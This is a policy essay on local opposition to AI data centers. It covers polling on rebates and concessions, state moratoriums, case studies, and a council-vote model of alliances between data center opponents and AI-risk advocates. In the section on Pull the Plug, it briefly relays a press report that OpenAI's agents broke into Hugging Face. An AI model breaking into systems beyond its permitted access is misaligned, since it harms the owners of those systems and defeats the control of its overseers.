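The National Security Institute asked 2,642 people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, rising to $25,000 in households earning between $75,000 and $150,000 and $50,000 in those earning more. Another 22% of non-supporters would accept only a payment above $1 million.

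About 17% of the sample already supported a data center. If a $10,000 rebate persuaded half of the others, support would reach nearly 60%. The institute calculates that paying this rebate to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is about 1% of the cost of building and equipping the reference campus, or as much as the developer would lose from a 12-day delay. In a suburban county of 400,000 people, the same rebate would cost $4 billion, more than the developer would lose from a six-month delay. This gives developers with a choice of sites another reason to look for places with few people.

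The 22% who refused a million dollars, about 18% of all adults, are the closest measure in these polls of unconditional opposition. But the question was only about money, and some of them might accept a smaller building further from their homes. Some people who named a modest price in the survey might also feel insulted if a company offered it.

The best-known evidence that payment can backfire comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a community that was a candidate for a nuclear waste site if they would accept it, and 50.8% said yes. When they repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident a few thousand dollars a year, support fell to 24.6%. Larger offers did hardly any better than smaller ones. They published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), arguing that many people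 had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty and that the money made it feel like a transaction.

Much of this probably doesn't apply to data centers. Switzerland had already produced its nuclear waste and had to put it somewhere. Few Americans feel a duty to host a Microsoft data center, so offering them money has less goodwill to undermine. Fewer than one in five people in the National Security Institute's survey supported a data center without payment, whereas half of those in the Swiss survey supported a nuclear waste site without payment.

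The Swiss result also concerns paying people to put up with a harm. Fair electricity rates and dry cooling reduce the harm itself, so residents have less reason to see them as a bribe. The local payment is the part of the package most likely to backfire, especially if a company offers cash to individuals shortly before a vote. Paying for a town's water system, as Microsoft did in Leesburg, seems safer because the improvement is connected to the problem.

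### Are people objecting to data centers or to AI?

A bill guarantee won't satisfy someone who opposes a data center because they dislike AI. Several pollsters think there are many such people. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First, which surveyed 2,007 adults in August with the think tank ITIF, says the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general as well as about water and energy. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits, but treat a proposed data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

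Masley thinks people mostly object to the data centers themselves. Brookings also describes public concern about rates, water and the environment as genuine. The best evidence for this view is a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, designed by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. He asked about a data center, a petrochemical facility, a car factory and a large warehouse. According to Harvard's Salata Institute, he concluded that people weigh data centers the same way as other big industrial projects. In Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), he said he was surprised that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices.

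Both studies could be right about the period they cover. When Ansolabehere ran his survey, Americans were still divided on data centers. By the summer, when the Virginia researchers began theirs, data centers had become a national political issue.

The Annenberg polls make it harder to attribute the recent rise in opposition to local data centers to growing dislike of AI. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI hardly changed. In the later poll, 39% expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade to be negative. People who already disliked AI may still have turned against data centers as they heard more about them and connected the two.

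Comparing two polls from early 2026 gives a hint in the other direction. Gallup's question mentioned only AI, while Heatmap's said that data centers also power the internet and apps. Among respondents who took a side, 72% opposed a data center in Gallup's poll and 65% in Heatmap's. The gap among all respondents was wider, at 71% to 52%, because about 20% of Heatmap's respondents took neither side, compared with 3% of Gallup's. The 7-point gap among those who took a side could come from the wording, or from one pollster using the phone and the other text messages.

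Other common arguments for the AI explanation are weaker than they look. *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Axios, 2026) reports that Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data center. But people who live hundreds of miles from a data center can pay for it through the capacity market. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites a Heatmap poll in which Americans were more willing to have a coal plant nearby than an AI data center. A coal plant is much dirtier, so pollution can't be the whole explanation, but a person worried about bills could sensibly prefer the plant because it adds to the electricity supply, while a data center draws on it.

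A good experiment would vary the building's purpose and its side effects separately. Some people would read about a site for AI and others about an identical site for banking and video. Half of each group would be told that the site would raise their bills and use local water, and the other half that it would not do either. If, for example, 55% opposed the harmless AI site and 30% opposed the harmless banking and video site, the 25-point difference would be an estimate of opposition to AI itself, which no bill guarantee could remove. If the two figures were nearly the same, developers could expect concessions to reduce opposition much more.

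### What organised opponents ask for

The opponents who stop data centers are usually organised groups that fill hearings, sue and lobby, so these groups' statements may be a better guide than polls to what a concession could achieve.

More than 500 groups have now backed a letter to Congress, organised by Food & Water Watch, calling for a national moratorium until adequate regulations are in place. Read literally, the letter makes their opposition conditional. But a developer can't meet the condition, because only lawmakers can write the regulations, and the groups could disagree for years about whether the rules were adequate. In its own case for a moratorium, Food & Water Watch (2026) also objects to sites that cover hundreds of acres and to the partnership it sees between technology and fossil fuel companies. Hourly-matched clean power would help with the complaint about fossil fuels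 but not the one about land.

The AI Now Institute comes closer to unconditional opposition. In *The Problem of Data Centers*, it says there is little evidence that the expansion benefits ordinary people, or even that anything justifies the demand for it. Someone who thinks a data center has no good purpose won't want it even if it is quiet and uses little water.

Some other environmental groups want data centers to meet conditions. NRDC Action Fund's *Virginia Is for Lovers…and for Smart Data Center Policy* (2026) announced a $250,000 advertising campaign for consumer protection and clean energy. It says growth shouldn't come at the expense of Virginians' finances, health or climate progress, and it discusses managing demand from data centers rather than ending it. Developers could meet the demands of two other groups without cancelling projects. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants regulators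 to charge connection costs to the customers that cause them, and California's Utility Reform Network wants a law that holds companies to their pledge.

Groups can also become harder to satisfy as data centers change. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, supported some data centers decades ago. The council's director of land policy described AOL's old campus to the Lincoln Institute's *Data Drain*. The data center there was a small part of a site with walking trails, tennis courts and, at its peak, 5,300 employees. Three large data centers have replaced the campus.

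Building unions mostly want the construction work, so their conditions tend to concern wages and training. For example, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June would require builders of data centers over 5 MW to pay prevailing wages, work with apprenticeship programmes and use American iron and steel (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

### New York's pause and the bill behind it

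In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said that industries profiting from data "must cover the costs of their expansion as it relates to utilities" (Hallum, 2026, *New York State Lawmakers Pass One-Year Data Center Construction Moratorium*). Technology companies made a similar promise to the White House a month later. On June 4, the state legislature still passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more.

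The act also contains versions of most of the remedies. According to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*, large data centers would have to pay for all the grid upgrades they need and for any increase in energy prices that their demand causes. The second requirement goes further than Virginia's tariff, because a campus that pushed up the capacity price would owe the increase for every buyer, not just its own small share. Lawyers and economists would probably argue for years about how much of any increase the campus had caused.

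Data centers of 5 MW or more would also have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Those over 20 MW would have a separate water rate and would have to invest in their host communities.

On July 14, before acting on the bill, Hochul issued an executive order that paused state environmental permits for up to a year so that environmental officials could study the effects of data centers. Burns reported later that month that the legislation had been set aside while the pause lasted.

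Opponents kept campaigning even after the pause gave them what they wanted most urgently. On December 2, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the act. Dalban reports that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted Hochul to sign it. If she signs, the act will take effect immediately and start its own one-year moratorium. The bill dies if the legislature has adjourned and she does not sign it within 30 days of receiving it, according to Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026).

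New York's opponents mostly seem willing to accept data centers if their conditions are met. Their coalition wrote detailed rules on how data centers should pay for power, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted none built. But its members want the conditions in law, and they didn't accept a temporary halt or a governor's promise as a substitute. Some may also support the act mainly because it would make data centers too expensive to build.

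### Maine, Tucson and Saline Township

The paper mill in Jay, Maine, closed in 2023, and the town had trouble finding a new use for it. A data center company eventually agreed to take the site, and Jay approved the project. Then the legislature passed a statewide 18-month moratorium on large data centers, with no exemption for the mill. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted the mill (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*).

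Jay, Maine, had an empty industrial site and few other offers, and it had little of the farmland or quiet that other towns are trying to protect. The veto shows how much a willing host town can matter even when most legislators want a pause, but Maine's other towns may not accept a data center.

In the desert city of Tucson, Arizona, the developer Beale Infrastructure offered to cool Project Blue with reclaimed water and to pay for the pipeline. Residents still objected to using so much water, and in August 2025 the city council unanimously refused to annex the site. The developer then switched to air cooling, which would need far less water and wouldn't depend on the city's supply. Opponents then objected to the project's electricity use and fought its power contract before state regulators, who approved the contract that December. Caltech reports that Amazon, the intended customer, withdrew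 because of local concern about water.

Project Blue's switch to dry cooling removed the complaint that had defeated the original plan, and the project survived. But many of the people who had made that complaint kept opposing the project for other reasons. If Amazon left for the reason Caltech gives, the developer also offered its best concession too late to keep Amazon as a customer.

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a campus of more than 1,000 MW for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the township settled the next month and let the project go ahead. In return, Related Digital agreed to use a closed-loop cooling system and pay about $14 million for local fire departments, farmland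 preservation and community projects. State regulators approved the project's electricity contracts in December.

The settlement doesn't show that residents found the offer fair. A small township was facing an expensive lawsuit that it might lose, and $14 million is less than a single day's delay would cost the reference campus. Officials in townships like Saline are also among the most opposed to data centers. In CLOSUP's *Respondent's support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, a University of Michigan survey of local officials, 63% of township officials opposed a large data center in or near their community and 10% supported one. Among city officials, 30% were in favour and 27% were against.

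### Tax breaks, land and secrecy

Some of the most common complaints have little to do with electricity or water. In the July poll from Americans for Responsible Innovation, voters were as concerned about taxpayer subsidies and deals without public input as about higher electricity bills, at 77% each.

Developers could give up their tax breaks. VanderHart (2026) reports that nearly 75% of Oregon voters oppose tax breaks for data centers. In Virginia, two-thirds want to end the state's sales-tax exemption, which costs $1.6 billion a year according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies. But in the Carnegie model, losing state incentives would cost the reference campus more than the whole package of other concessions. A developer that offered that package but kept its tax break would still have a benefit that most voters in both states oppose.

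Objections about land are harder to meet, because every campus needs some. In Public First's August poll, 56% of people planning to vote Democrat in the midterms and 44% of those planning to vote Republican would rather leave land undeveloped than have a data center on it. A developer can choose an old factory or mill, as in Jay, but few such sites have room for 1,000 MW of computing and a power line that can supply it. Paying to preserve farmland elsewhere, as in Saline, may satisfy a conservation group without helping the people who live next to the new buildings.

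Secrecy makes the other concessions less believable. In Tucson, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and residents learned from the press that the project was for Amazon. People who discover that officials hid a company's name have good reason to doubt the company's promises about water. They may also punish the officials. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member who had supported a $6 billion data center.

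Public hearings and disclosure cost developers almost nothing, but they can take time and help opponents organise. New York's bill would make developers of large data centers hold a public hearing at least three months before getting a permit and disclose their energy use, water use and subsidies. A developer that planned ahead could hold the hearing while it waited for a grid connection. If the rule added three months to the schedule, the delay would cost far more than the hearing.

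## What concessions do to an alliance with AI-risk advocates

A developer needs to satisfy only enough opponents to win a vote, so concessions could split an alliance even if many residents refuse them. A small model of a town council shows how this could happen and what might prevent it.

### A nine-seat council

Suppose the reference campus needs five votes from a nine-member council. Two members already support it. Each of the other seven has one objection and will switch sides if the developer deals with it. The costs of meeting these objections are the high estimates from the package of concessions priced earlier.

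| Main concern | Seats | What would win the vote | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and tax revenue | 2 | Nothing more | $0 |
| Water | 2 | Dry cooling | $71 million |
| Electricity bills | 2 | Full grid charges | $133 million |
| Local services | 1 | Local payment | $25 million |
| Climate | 1 | Clean power matched hour by hour | $237 million |
| AI risk | 1 | Slower AI development | Not for sale |

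The developer needs three more votes. The cheapest way to get them is to offer dry cooling and the local payment for $96 million a year, about a fifth of the cost of the full package. The campus then passes by five votes to four, and the members worried about bills and climate get nothing, although they would have settled too.

Only a slowdown would satisfy the alliance's AI-risk member. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs the campus $5.4 billion, while paying an extra $96 million a year reduces its value by about $0.6 billion. The developer would have to give up about nine times as much to win this member's vote as to win the other three combined, and it still couldn't promise that its competitors would wait.

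### When the alliance holds

Doubt about the developer's promises can keep the opponents together. Suppose the water members think a dry-cooled campus would leave the town better off by 2 units, but a campus that broke its promise would leave it worse off by 10. If *p* is the chance that the developer keeps its word, they vote yes only when

2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 83%.

If they are 70% sure, the offer fails, and the developer has to win over the bill members instead. Together with the local payment, that costs $158 million a year. If the bill members doubt it too, the developer can get only four votes and the campus fails. But the developer can reduce doubt by accepting dry cooling as a condition of its permit or by posting collateral. Many opponents are campaigning for this kind of binding rule. If they succeed, they will have one less reason to stay in the alliance.

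Now suppose everyone believes the promises, but the water, bill and AI-risk members agree that none will vote yes until all are satisfied. They hold five seats, so they can block the campus. But the developer needs to win over only one of the larger groups. If the water members leave, they get dry cooling, and the bill members may get nothing. The bill members know this, so they have a reason to leave first.

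The water and bill members could also stay loyal to each other and drop the AI-risk member. The developer can satisfy both of them for $204 million a year and win the vote six to three. The two members would have to turn down a campus they would otherwise accept to stay in the three-way agreement.

The water and bill members have more reason to include the AI-risk member if they need that vote. Suppose four of the nine members support the campus from the start, and the other five are two water members, two bill members and the AI-risk member. The opponents can block the campus only if all five vote no. The AI-risk member's vote gives the others their bargaining power, but they can still accept a concession and leave the alliance.

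The AI-risk member can gain something only by demanding less than a slowdown. One possibility is a rule requiring any AI company that uses the campus to let outside experts test its new models. If that rule cost the developer less than $71 million a year, it would be the cheapest way to get the fifth vote. The AI-risk member would then settle, and the water members would be left out of the deal.

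The alliance can also hold if its members come to share the AI-risk concern. The next table uses the original council and shows what happens if members change their minds one at a time and can then no longer be won over with concessions.

| Members who now share the AI-risk concern | Cheapest way to five votes | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No others | Water, local services | $96 million |
| One water member | Bills, local services | $158 million |
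| And one bill member | Water, bills, local services | $229 million |
| And the local services member | Water, bills, climate | $441 million |
| And the climate member | None | Campus blocked |

To stop the campus, AI-risk advocates would have to persuade four of the six conditional opponents. Persuading one or two would only make the campus more expensive. If they persuaded three, the developer could still build it, but the concessions would reduce its value by about $2.8 billion, roughly half as much as a one-year delay would. A developer that lost the vote could also try the next town, where the advocates would have to start again.

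### Benefits without recognition

The sociologist William Gamson described a similar outcome in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group won benefits for the people it spoke for, and whether its opponents came to accept it as those people's legitimate representative. He used the term "preemption" for cases where a group won benefits without acceptance. Its supporters may then drift away because they have part of what they wanted, and the group has no established role in the next decision. In the model, the water group risks preemption, while the AI-risk group gets neither benefits nor acceptance.

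Ireland shows why the lack of recognition matters. Campaigners there formed a coalition to support a bill for a moratorium on data centers. In 2021 the grid operator stopped issuing connections around Dublin because it feared blackouts. This gave the campaigners a halt, but no elected body had voted for it. Waging Nonviolence, a publication about protest movements, reports that when the halt lapsed in December 2025, the campaigners had no political victory to defend. Three environmental groups are now suing to overturn the rules that replaced it.

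In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, opponents of a 200 MW Meta data center lost the council vote in December 2021 but then won a majority on the council. The Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company gave up the project by July 2022. The national government then restricted data centers above 70 MW to two sites. Because the opponents had gained political power, their victory was harder to undo than a grid operator's technical decision.

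A Google project in Uruguay is closer to the council example. Campaigners went to court in 2022 to find out how the company planned to cool its data center, and learned that it would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. The project went ahead after Google made it smaller and agreed not to use water for cooling. This was a real improvement for people worried about drinking water, but people worried about AI gained only a smaller data center.

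Preemption can also fail. Governor Hochul's pause gave New York's campaigners the halt they wanted while the legislature's bill was pending, but they kept pressing her to sign it.

### Cooperation in London

Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, where unions and environmentalists marched together. In *Coalitions of Contention* (2006), they distinguished event coalitions, which form for a particular protest or campaign, from enduring coalitions, whose members choose to work together long term. Concessions should threaten an enduring coalition more, because members of an event coalition don't expect to stay together.

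AI-risk advocates have mostly formed event coalitions so far. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI, an international group that wants to pause the development of the most advanced AI, marched through London with a new group, Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Frieda Lurken, one of Pull the Plug's founders, also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

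About 300 people were at the march at its peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Many marchers brought up data centers and water use. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centers around the UK that weekend, supported the march. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while other speakers talked about corporate power and the effects of AI on jobs and children. The day ended with small-group discussions where the organisers encouraged people to disagree respectfully.

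Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks AI could cause human extinction, attended the march and wrote that it felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he didn't want to support. He agreed that groups with deep disagreements should cooperate where they can, but didn't feel the other side was doing so.

Kai Williams tells this story in Understanding AI to help explain why a broad coalition is hard to build. The potential allies disagree about what the threat is. Brian Merchant, who writes about labor and technology, told him that Bernie Sanders's comments on extinction had been "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Unions also lack a single clear demand comparable to a pause or a moratorium. AI-risk groups and Sanders's supporters have backed opposing candidates. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, a political fund led by an AI safety advocate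 supported Representative Valerie Foushee, while Sanders endorsed Nida Allam. Foushee won narrowly.

Williams also found some overlap. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, supported a California AI safety bill in 2024, and local data center activists sometimes mention where AI is heading. Michaël Trazzi, who organized the San Francisco protest in March, avoided detailed arguments about how a pause would work and asked only that each company pause if the others did. That helped bring in more people, but it postponed disagreements that a lasting coalition would have to settle.

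Some people now seem to be crossing between the camps. An October press report, reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, describes a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug because of AI's catastrophic risks. She became alarmed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. The same report says about 100 people a week volunteered for PauseAI after the Hugging Face attack, and 681 in the week of the researcher's warning. These events seem to have drawn people in faster than any alliance had.

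### What moves people to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested which arguments about AI make people willing to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 participants to read arguments about different harms, 11 in all. Environmental harm best predicted willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, and human extinction came last.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the participants were British adults and that the researchers had registered their plans in advance. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

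These results have several limits:

- British adults may respond differently from Americans who live near a proposed data center or pay PJM's capacity prices.
- The index ranks the arguments but doesn't mean that the environmental one produced seven times as much action.
- Signing a petition during a study takes much less effort than going to council meetings for a year, and this petition was about AI regulation, not data centers.
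- The researchers also found that anger was the emotion most closely linked to action. They assigned arguments to people at random, but they couldn't assign feelings, so this result says less about cause and effect.

The researchers had warned in their Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in controlled conditions might not mobilise people outside them. The application also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the organisation's recent funders, and that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centers and AI. This funding link is a reason to check the environmental result against other studies.

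*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, partly agrees. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, but that jobs and children had the most. The two studies used different messages and measured responses differently, so either could be right about jobs. Both suggest that extinction is a poor opening argument for most people.

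The LessWrong essay supports this by comparing the London march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and in the October report, a warning about extinction coincided with PauseAI's best week for new volunteers. Extinction may be a weak message in a survey but a stronger one after a frightening news story.

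If the trial is right, AI-risk advocates have a good reason to seek environmental allies. But some of these allies may be the easiest for a developer to satisfy. In the council example, the developer wins two votes by spending $71 million a year on dry cooling. Anger could make people harder to satisfy, especially anger about secrecy or a company's power over their town. The trial didn't test this, because nobody offered the participants a concession. A useful follow-up would be to offer dry cooling or clean power to people who had just signed the petition, then ask if they still wanted AI regulated.

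Being open about extinction may not drive these allies away. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which the LessWrong essay cites, reading about existential risk made people in the US and UK more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as a top priority. On that view, AI-risk advocates need to make an existing worry more important to their allies, which should be easier than creating one.

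### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The national moratorium bill is meant to link the groups' demands. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would require developers to stop building or upgrading AI data centers on the day it became law. They could resume only after Congress had passed laws that met all the conditions below and expressly ended the moratorium.

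| Condition | Who most wants it | Can they get it some other way? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers don't raise consumers' bills | Ratepayers | Partly, through state tariffs |
| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Climate and water groups | Partly, through clean power and dry cooling |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Neighbours | Yes, where local boards can refuse |
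| They receive no government subsidies | Opponents of tax breaks | Yes, if a state ends its tax breaks |
| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | Building unions | Yes, by agreement with a developer |
| Policies prevent job losses from AI and share its wealth | Workers | Only in small part, through union contracts |
| The federal government approves AI products before release | AI-risk advocates | Only through another federal law |

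*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes the aim as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings fit that description. They quote warnings from scientists and AI executives, and only one of the 16 is about a particular data center's electricity use. Most of the bill's conditions, however, address the concerns of people other than AI-risk advocates.

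For AI-risk advocates, the bill has some advantages over local bans. It would stop projects already under construction, including the campuses where companies plan to train their most capable models. It would also make it harder for companies to move abroad, by banning exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. But existing data centers could still train models, and because the condition on AI safety applies to products before their release, a company might be able to build a dangerous model and use it internally without federal approval.

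Groups with another way to get what they want could settle earliest. Building unions are the most likely to do so, because a moratorium takes work from their members and a developer can offer them a labor agreement directly. Neighbours might lose interest when the project near them fails. Ratepayers could settle for strong state tariffs or a narrower federal law. If these groups left, AI-risk advocates and workers worried about automation would have to defend a moratorium that had lost much of its support.

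The bill's supporters could still split after it became law. A later Congress could pass an act that protects electricity customers, ends the moratorium and drops the review of AI products. But under the bill, construction would stay halted until Congress passed a new law, whereas today companies can keep building unless lawmakers stop them. Senators usually need 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so 41 who insisted on the AI safety condition could keep the moratorium in place. AI-risk advocates might then have the deciding votes, which they lack on most town councils.

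They are far from that position. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the House version had nine co-sponsors in June, all Democrats. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

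The bill's more realistic purpose is to bring the groups together. Nat Purser, who wrote the Asterisk essay, thinks the bill bundles so many demands that Congress becomes less likely to meet any of them. She also thinks chip exports shouldn't depend on whether another country adopts American labor and environmental priorities. Her criticism is strong if the bill is a plan for governing AI, but weaker if it is an attempt to form a coalition, because a narrower bill would give most of the groups less reason to support it.

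### Join, stay out or build on it

An alliance with data center opponents could bring AI-risk advocates more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety campaigners may not achieve their aims without many more supporters from outside the field. Data center opponents already have that base and have won local votes. Some AI-risk advocates therefore propose helping with local bans in return for a clause about AI. For example, a county ban might also forbid companies to offer untested models there, or a state ballot measure might include a rule on the most advanced models. Supporters of the ban could accept such a clause without giving up much, and it would introduce some voters to the idea of testing AI models.

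A county probably couldn't enforce a rule about which models a company releases, and a court might strike down that clause while leaving the rules on water and noise. A developer could also settle with the other objectors and ignore the clause. At county level, the proposal's value would be mostly educational. It makes more sense at state level, where lawmakers have broader powers and a clause on testing could survive after the dispute over buildings ended.

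Masley gives the best case for staying out of such an alliance, though he calls his views speculative. He worries that voters will judge how tough politicians are on AI by whether they support moratoriums. A politician who had voted for a data center ban could claim to have dealt with AI, even if the ban hadn't made AI much safer, and voters might have lost interest by the time someone proposed regulating the models.

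He also thinks the campaign against data centers misleads people about AI. People who believe each chatbot request wastes a shocking amount of water on a useless answer will find it harder to believe that the same technology could become dangerously powerful. AI-risk advocates already ask people to accept surprising claims about the future. Advocates who repeat false statistics about water give people less reason to trust them on anything else.

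This is a good reason not to make false claims, but AI-risk advocates could join a campaign without making any. They could ask a developer to disclose its water demand on the hottest day, or support a tariff that protects households, and say openly that they also want slower AI development. Being associated with their allies is a harder problem, because they can't control what those allies say, and voters may not distinguish between speakers at the same rally. Purser adds that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. That risk is greater with the Sanders bill than in local fights, where conservatives and progressives often oppose the same project.

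Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks could be part of good AI policy. The Sanders bill comes close to that. His disagreement with people who want to join is therefore partly about whether local campaigns can lead to a national law. If they can't, he sees almost no benefit to weigh against the harms.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders take a middle position in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They think objections about land, energy and the local environment are legitimate, but that AI companies can withstand losing a significant share of their proposed sites. They want campaigners to treat the opposition as a starting point and move on to regulating AI, taxing its computing and limiting corporate influence in politics. Someone who cares about who controls AI would still have a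 reason to stay involved after a developer fixes the water supply.

But such a movement might not help AI-risk advocates much. Schneier and Sanders see the concentration of wealth and power as the main danger, and they treat much of the AI safety talk as marketing by rival companies. A water campaigner who followed their advice would have broader political goals but might trust AI-risk advocates less. In the model, this person would no longer settle for dry cooling, but might accept a tax on AI companies while development continued at the same pace.

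The LessWrong essay gives a more hopeful account of how narrow campaigns can grow into broader ones, citing the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death drew attention to harmful content on Instagram. Her case helped lead to the Online Safety Act, which created much wider duties for online platforms. The author concedes that the overlap between popular campaigns and the rules needed for the most advanced AI is the least proven part of the argument. Data center disputes seem further from those rules than child safety is, because a town can solve its water problem without learning anything about the AI models running there.

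### What delay is worth before a settlement

Even an alliance that breaks up may delay a project first. To estimate what that delay is worth to AI-risk advocates, suppose the world's AI data centers grow from Epoch AI's estimate of 30,000 MW at the end of 2025 to 60,000 MW a year later, and keep doubling every year. If opponents keep the 1,000 MW reference campus from opening on time, the world is behind by

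log₂(60,000 ÷ 59,000) = 0.024 years, or about 9 days of growth in computing power.

If computing power accounts for a third of AI progress, as in the earlier calculation, that is a delay of about three days. The delay ends when the campus opens and the missing computing power becomes available. Delaying ten such campuses together would put AI progress about a month behind. Both estimates assume the chips sit unused. If the company can install them somewhere else, the delay is smaller.

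A short halt sometimes becomes permanent. Howell Township adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer later withdrew. But another developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar project about a hundred miles away. AI-risk advocates therefore can't assume that stopping a project in one town reduces the total amount of computing.

Slowing AI is more useful if someone uses the time gained. Purser asks what supporters of a moratorium would do with that time, and suggests government testing of the most advanced models and protection for whistleblowers. A three-day delay barely changes the chance of passing such laws. A two-year campaign might help more if AI-risk advocates spend it persuading lawmakers and recruiting people who stay after the local dispute ends, though the benefit would then come more from that political work than from the slowdown.

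The terms of a settlement also affect how long it delays the campus. Dry cooling, which wins over the water members in the model, need not cause any delay, but requiring new clean power to be running before the campus opens could delay it by nearly three years. Climate groups have their own reason to want that rule, so AI-risk advocates could support it without asking those groups to change their goals.

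A developer that needed only one more vote would choose dry cooling instead, so the slower requirement is more likely to work as a state law than as an offer to a town council. AI-risk advocates who campaigned for it would also have to admit that they wanted the delay, because a climate group that found out later might not work with them again.

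## What support AI-risk advocates would have left

Even if developers settled every dispute over bills, emissions and water, nurses could still object to software that overrides their judgment, parents to chatbots that harm their children, and some AI researchers to a technology they fear losing control of. But people can worry about AI without wanting to slow it down, and many might accept much milder measures.

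The last column of the table is an inference from each group's demands, because in most cases nobody has made it an offer.

| Group | What it wants | Would that slow AI? | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' and professors' unions | Limits on AI at work, and a data center moratorium | The moratorium would; limits at work hardly would | Contracts with hospitals and universities |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that don't harm children | Hardly | Age checks and parental controls |
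| Humans First, a conservative group | Local consent to data centers, strict vetting of AI | Vetting could delay new products | Open deals with towns, or a deal backed by Trump |
| AI company staff | The means to slow AI later | Not by itself | Government research and international talks |
| Scientists who want superintelligence banned | A ban until it is safe | Yes | Strong evidence of safety |

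### Unions and parents

National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, explains in its fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that it supports the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as a way to pause AI development. The union wants proof that AI is safe and effective, and laws against using it to replace nurses' judgment. The American Association of University Professors has also endorsed the bill. Its announcement mentions energy and water but is mostly about job losses, unreliable software and the growing power of a few companies.

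A hospital or university could settle some of these complaints in a labor contract, but a developer can't settle them with a better cooling system. Nurses have won contracts that bar hospitals from using AI that replaces or deskills their clinical judgment. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors won control over digital copies of themselves, and studios agreed not to replace writers with generative AI, according to Understanding AI. Neither agreement limited what AI companies could train.

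However, winning these protections in contracts hasn't ended the nurses' support for the moratorium. They already had the protections at some hospitals when they endorsed it, and they want the same protections in law, which their employers can't grant.

Child safety has more support among Republicans. Senator Josh Hawley calls it the most immediate AI issue, and the White House's proposed AI framework begins with measures to protect children. But AI companies can address much of this concern by changing their products, which need not slow AI. OpenAI, for example, added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025 and continued to train more capable models.

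Some parents have asked for more than that. In December 2025, over 150 of them signed a letter urging New York's governor to approve a bill on the most advanced AI models. Such help with a specific bill may be worth more to AI-risk advocates than general agreement that AI is dangerous.

### Conservatives who distrust AI companies

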